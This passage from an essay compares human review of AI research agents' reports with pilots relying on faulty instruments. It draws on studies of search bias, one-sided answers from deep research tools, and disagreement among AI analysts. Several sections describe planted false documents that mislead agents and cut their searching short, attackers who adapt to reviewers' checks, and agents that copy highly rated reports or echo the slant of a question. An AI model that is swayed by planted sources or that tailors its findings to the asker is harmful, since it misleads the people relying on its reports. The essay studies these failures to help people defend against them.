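Xiao and colleagues also tried to correct for the selection. Their method predicts the score of every document in the set, then adjusts the prediction using the documents the agent opened. An opened document counts for more if the agent was unlikely to open it, because it stands in for others the agent probably missed. The correction reduced wrong verdicts from 49% to 31%. But it needs a list of every available document and a log of the agent's chance of choosing each one, and someone reviewing a commercial product's report normally has neither.

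Even the log can't help with documents that the agent had no chance of reaching. Suppose there are 20 documents on a question, and the 15 within the agent's reach have an average score of +0.2. The other five could average anything from −1 to +1, so the average for all 20 lies somewhere between

0.75 × 0.2 − 0.25 = −0.10 and 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 = +0.40

A reviewer could read all 15 without a single slip and still not know which side the evidence favours.

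A planted or mistaken document can also lead an AI agent to stop searching sooner. *DRNoise* (2026) added one plausible document that directly stated a wrong answer, while keeping the task, the true records and the search tool the same. When agents adopted the wrong answer, they also tended to search less and read fewer of the true records, so a reviewer would have had fewer of those records to check the answer against.

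### One-sided and incomplete answers in real products

*DeepTRACE*, the audit of public AI research tools from August 2025, included 168 questions from ProCon, a website that sets out both sides of public debates. An answer counted as one-sided if it lacked either a statement for or a statement against. A single sentence for the other side was therefore enough to pass, but most answers still failed:

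| Tool | One-sided answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 55% |
| You.com deep research | 63% |
| Perplexity deep research | 63% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 80% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 95% |

Many of the questions were leading, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", so it was reasonable to answer them with reasons for one side. But GPT-5's deep research mode also gave one-sided answers to opposite versions of the same question, and the answers matched the wording each time. An altimeter's reading doesn't depend on what the pilot hopes to see. An AI model did the labelling for these figures, and the companies have since changed their products.

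Answers to narrower questions can be incomplete too. Elicit is an AI tool that searches for research papers. *Evaluation of AI Tools Versus the PRISMA Method for Literature Search* compared its results with four published reviews on glaucoma, an eye disease. Elicit found 15 of the 30 studies in the first review, 2 of 32 in the second, 6 of 14 in the third and 3 of 30 in the fourth, about a quarter of the total. Someone who saw only Elicit's list would have seen relevant papers and no sign that 80 others were missing.

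Lists of studies that people compile also have gaps. *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses* reports that in all four of its case studies, Elicit found eligible studies that the original reviews had not included. It still concludes that the tool may not be ready to replace ordinary searching. A reviewer gains most from having both lists, since each shows studies missing from the other.

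Some AI tools could show reviewers more of what is missing. One participant in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ranked the specification display highest because it showed what the agent "seemed to be unable to find". But such a display can list only what the agent looked for, and the clinic's AI never looked for a bulletin under the drug's brand name.

### Questions without one right answer

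The Aeroperú aircraft had one true altitude at every moment, even if its instruments showed the wrong one. Many of the questions people give to AI systems have no single correct answer, which makes the reviewer's position even worse.

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026), AI agents analysed three datasets. For each dataset, every agent received the same hypothesis and an exact definition of the quantity to estimate. A separate AI auditor rejected a third of the 4,946 runs as unsound, but the remaining 3,303 still produced conflicting results. For example, one hypothesis was that Americans who watch more television news have policy views that fit their political label more closely. Runs that passed the audit gave both positive and negative estimates from the same survey data.

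The agents' instructions also affected their conclusions. Some agents were told that the hypothesis was implausible, while others were told to look for results that supported it. The second group supported the hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points more often, depending on the dataset. A reviewer who receives only the finished analysis may never see these instructions.

When two altimeters show different altitudes, at least one is wrong, but two analyses can differ without either being wrong. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) describes a study that gave 150 agents ten years of trading records for a large US share fund and asked, among other things, how trading volume had changed. The middle half of the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points a year. Nearly all the variation came from whether agents measured volume in dollars or in shares. Among agents that made the same choice,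 the spread was at most 0.25 points. When a share price rises, the value traded can grow while the number of shares traded falls, so "yes" and "no" can both be correct answers to "Did volume increase?"

Agreement between the agents is also an unreliable sign that they are right. Gao and Xiao had the agents revise their work after written reviews from other AI systems, and the spread of their results barely changed. When the agents were then shown the five highest-rated reports, the spread collapsed, mainly because they copied those reports. Anyone who read only the final versions would have seen strong agreement.

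One response is to run every defensible version of an analysis and see how often the conclusion holds. Gao and Xiao did this for ten published studies from a management journal. One AI agent listed the possible choices, another removed the invalid ones and a third ran the rest, which produced 1,755 estimates. Depending on the study, the published direction of the result held in 22% to 100% of the valid versions. The studies mostly didn't mention the choices that could overturn their conclusions. This cost tens of dollars per study, so a reviewer of statistical work could reasonably ask for it.

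This is harder for a question such as whether a city should build a tram line. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026) argues that AI answers to open-ended questions rest on hidden decisions about how to frame the question, what to assume and what to value. No program can run through every set of values and count the results.

The question can also change during the work. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study revised what they wanted once they saw the agent's results. An aircraft's altitude changes too, but the meaning of "altitude" doesn't. Researchers who test AI reports have the same difficulty with their answer keys. *DeepFact* (2026) publishes each claim in its test set with a current label and the reasons for it, so others can challenge and correct the label.

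### Mistakes that never come to light

US rules require aircraft designers to show that certain combinations of failures are "extremely improbable", which in practice means about one in a billion flight hours. The FAA's detailed guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, has sections on estimating failure probabilities and on common causes. Designers can calculate these probabilities because mechanics notice when parts fail and manufacturers count the failures. When an aircraft crashes, investigators search the wreckage, which is how they found the tape on flight 603.

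A wrong figure in a report may go unnoticed for years. Suppose two consultancies each deliver 1,000 reports. At the first, 20 reports contain a serious mistake, and clients discover one mistake in ten. At the second, 4 reports do, and clients discover half of the mistakes. Both firms hear about two mistakes. The number of complaints depends on the error rate multiplied by the share of errors clients discover, and neither firm can separate the two. If the first firm's clients became busier and discovered only one mistake in twenty, complaints would halve with no improvement in the work.

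The share of errors that are discovered varies widely. An opposing lawyer has good reason to look up the cases cited in a court filing, which is how the fake decisions in the Avianca lawsuit were discovered within weeks. A company's internal market forecast has no such reader. Even errors that are easy to check can go unnoticed. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) cites a report that papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, contained more than 100 references invented by AI. Other researchers review papers before NeurIPS accepts them, so they had presumably missed these references.

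Aircraft can have undiscovered faults as well. In a proposed rule, the FAA defined a latent failure as one "not apparent to the flightcrew or maintenance personnel". Airlines look for these with scheduled inspections. An organisation can similarly check a random sample of accepted work, such as the clinic's treatment plans. But the sample gives an error rate only if somebody can establish the right answer for each item, which is feasible for drug doses and nearly impossible for five-year market forecasts. On the whole, then, missing feedback leaves the reviewer worse off than the crew.

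### Someone may adapt to the checks

Someone who plants a false document intends to mislead reviewers and can study what they check, whereas the tape was left on the static ports after polishing with no such intent. This puts reviewers in a worse position than the pilots.

Suppose documents can be faulty in five ways, and a firm's checks catch 90% of the faults in four of them and 10% in the fifth. If faults arise by accident and are equally common in all five, the checks catch 74% of them. An attacker who knows the firm's procedure will always use the fifth way, and the checks will catch only 10% of those faults. A firm that tested its checks only on accidental faults would overestimate its protection against this attacker more than sevenfold.

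The attacker can also adapt as reviewers improve. If reviewers begin to reject pages without a named author, the attacker will name one on the next planted page. Zhu and colleagues found that checks before and after the research reduced false conclusions but did not eliminate them. They recommend verifying evidence whenever it enters the agent's notes and again when the agent writes its report.

A firm can make its checks harder for an attacker to predict by choosing some of them at random after the AI has finished. It can also use references that the attacker can't change, such as a court's own register. Pilots face deliberate deception too, since false satellite signals have misled aircraft near war zones. But an attacker usually needs a transmitter to deceive an aircraft, while almost anyone can publish a misleading web page.

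### What a reviewer can do that a crew can't

The reviewer also has advantages over the pilot. When the controller told the crew "9,700", the number came with no date, author or account of how it was obtained. A document often has all of these, and a reader can also notice when one paragraph contradicts another. A pilot can't check an altimeter reading in these ways. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study of trace displays, five of the twelve participants raised concerns about information the agent had taken from AI-generated search summaries, and six raised concerns about information it had taken only from page titles in search results.

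The nearest equivalent on a flight deck is a warning that a signal has been lost. The FAA requires instruments that show navigation data from an outside source to warn the crew if losing that source makes the data unreliable. Such a warning responds to a missing signal, not a plausible wrong one. Air was still leaking past the tape on the Aeroperú flight, so its instruments were receiving a wrong signal rather than none. Missing pages are also easy for a reviewer to spot. DeepTRACE's software failed to fetch about 15% of the sources it tried because of paywalls or dead links, which a person clicking on the links would notice at once. Reading closely helps less with a lapsed guideline, which looks the same as when it was correct, and even less with a planted paper that has an author, a date and a method.

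Reviewers also usually have more time. The Aeroperú crew had 29 minutes, in the dark, with false alarms sounding, and they couldn't stop the aircraft to think. The caseworker at the tenants' charity could leave the letter until the morning. But people don't always use the time they have. Eight of the twelve participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study wanted to leave the agent running while they did something else, and one said it was hard to go back over work they hadn't checked immediately. Some reviewers, such as doctors treating a bleeding patient, have no more time than a pilot.

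A reviewer's greatest advantage over the pilots is that she can look for evidence outside the material she shares with the AI. The crew could speak only to a controller whose altitude figure came from their own transponder. The caseworker can telephone the appeals office, and the finance manager can walk to the warehouse and count. Extra time and careful reading only help a reviewer get more out of the shared material.

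But the reviewer has to think to ask. The terrain warning on flight 603 sounded without anyone requesting it, whereas no alarm goes off in the clinic when a guideline lapses. All three advantages help only if she uses them, but the AI's choice of sources affects her whether or not she acts.

### A short list, settled in advance

Aircraft designers can choose independent references years before a flight because pilots have only a few essential quantities to track: attitude (how the aircraft is tilted), direction, airspeed and altitude. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Flight and navigation instruments* (2024) lists the instruments an airliner must have, including a clock with a sweep-second hand. The list is the same for every flight, so once designers have found a second way to measure something, they don't have to do it again. For example, according to AviationPros' *Broken Instruments,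 Can It Fly?*, the standby attitude display must have its own inertial sensor and not depend on the normal systems.

Designers can also identify beforehand many of the causes that could make several instruments fail together. The Code of Federal Regulations requires the pitot tubes of duplicate airspeed indicators to be far enough apart that a collision with one bird can't damage both. The FAA's proposed rule put the burden of proof on the designer by counting any set of occurrences that "cannot be shown to be independent" as a single failure.

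For open-ended work, nobody can list the right checks in advance. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) describes how Bertran and colleagues sorted their AI analysts' decisions into a fixed set of categories. About a third of the 1,120 items didn't fit, and in one example, a decision outside the categories changed the conclusion. Those analysts all had a fixed dataset and hypothesis, whereas a research assistant might deal with tram costs on Monday and housing law on Tuesday, and an independent reference for one is useless for the other. The reviewer therefore has to do the designer's job of choosing an independent reference as well as the pilot's job of consulting it, often in the few minutes she has for one answer.

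An organisation can prepare part of this work in advance. The specialist society's list, for example, can be used for every blood-thinner dose the clinic prescribes. The more often the same kind of question comes up, the more the reviewer's position resembles the pilot's.

### Invoice matching, where the comparison fits

Some office work looks much like instrument flying. Suppose a school orders 100 chairs at £40 each, and the supplier sends an invoice for £4,000. An AI system compares the invoice with the order, finds that they match and recommends payment. But the caretaker counted 90 chairs when they arrived, and his delivery record shows that the school should pay £3,600.

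Every purchase has the same few details to check, namely the supplier, item, quantity, price and bank account, and each has one right value. The school can therefore choose once which references to check them against. The office writes the order, the caretaker writes the delivery record from his own count, and someone confirms the bank account by telephone before the first payment. Software can refuse to release any payment until all three are in place, so nobody has to remember to ask for them. The same approach suits payroll hours and stock counts.

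A common-cause failure can happen here too. If the caretaker is busy and copies "100" from the supplier's delivery slip, all three documents agree and the school pays for ten chairs it never received. Like the Lima controller's altitude, his record is then not an independent check.

A supplier who receives too little will complain, but one who receives too much may not, so the school's count of past mistakes undercounts overpayments. Fraudsters also send false invoices and false changes of bank details, and unlike a blocked sensor, they adapt to the school's checks.

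The lessons of aviation therefore carry over to the school's invoices much better than to an open-ended research report:

| Lesson from aviation | Invoice matching | Open-ended research report |
|---|---|---|
| Measure each essential quantity in two separate ways | Yes, and the school chooses the references once | Partly, because each question needs a new reference |
| Treat two sources as dependent until someone shows otherwise | Yes | Yes, especially when several pages agree |
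| Name the common causes in advance | Mostly, apart from new kinds of fraud | Only a few, such as copied press releases |
| Bring up the second source without anyone asking | Yes, by blocking payment until the delivery record exists | Only for questions that recur |
| Warn when a source is missing | Yes | Partly, because software can flag a page that failed to open but not one that the AI never looked for |
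| Treat a disagreement as a sign of a fault | Yes | Partly, because two sound analyses can differ |
| Work out failure rates from past failures | Partly, because overpaid suppliers may stay silent | Rarely, because most mistakes may never surface |
| Inspect regularly for faults that nobody has noticed | Yes | Partly, for documents that many reports rely on |
| Take an unexpected warning from an independent source seriously | Yes | Yes |
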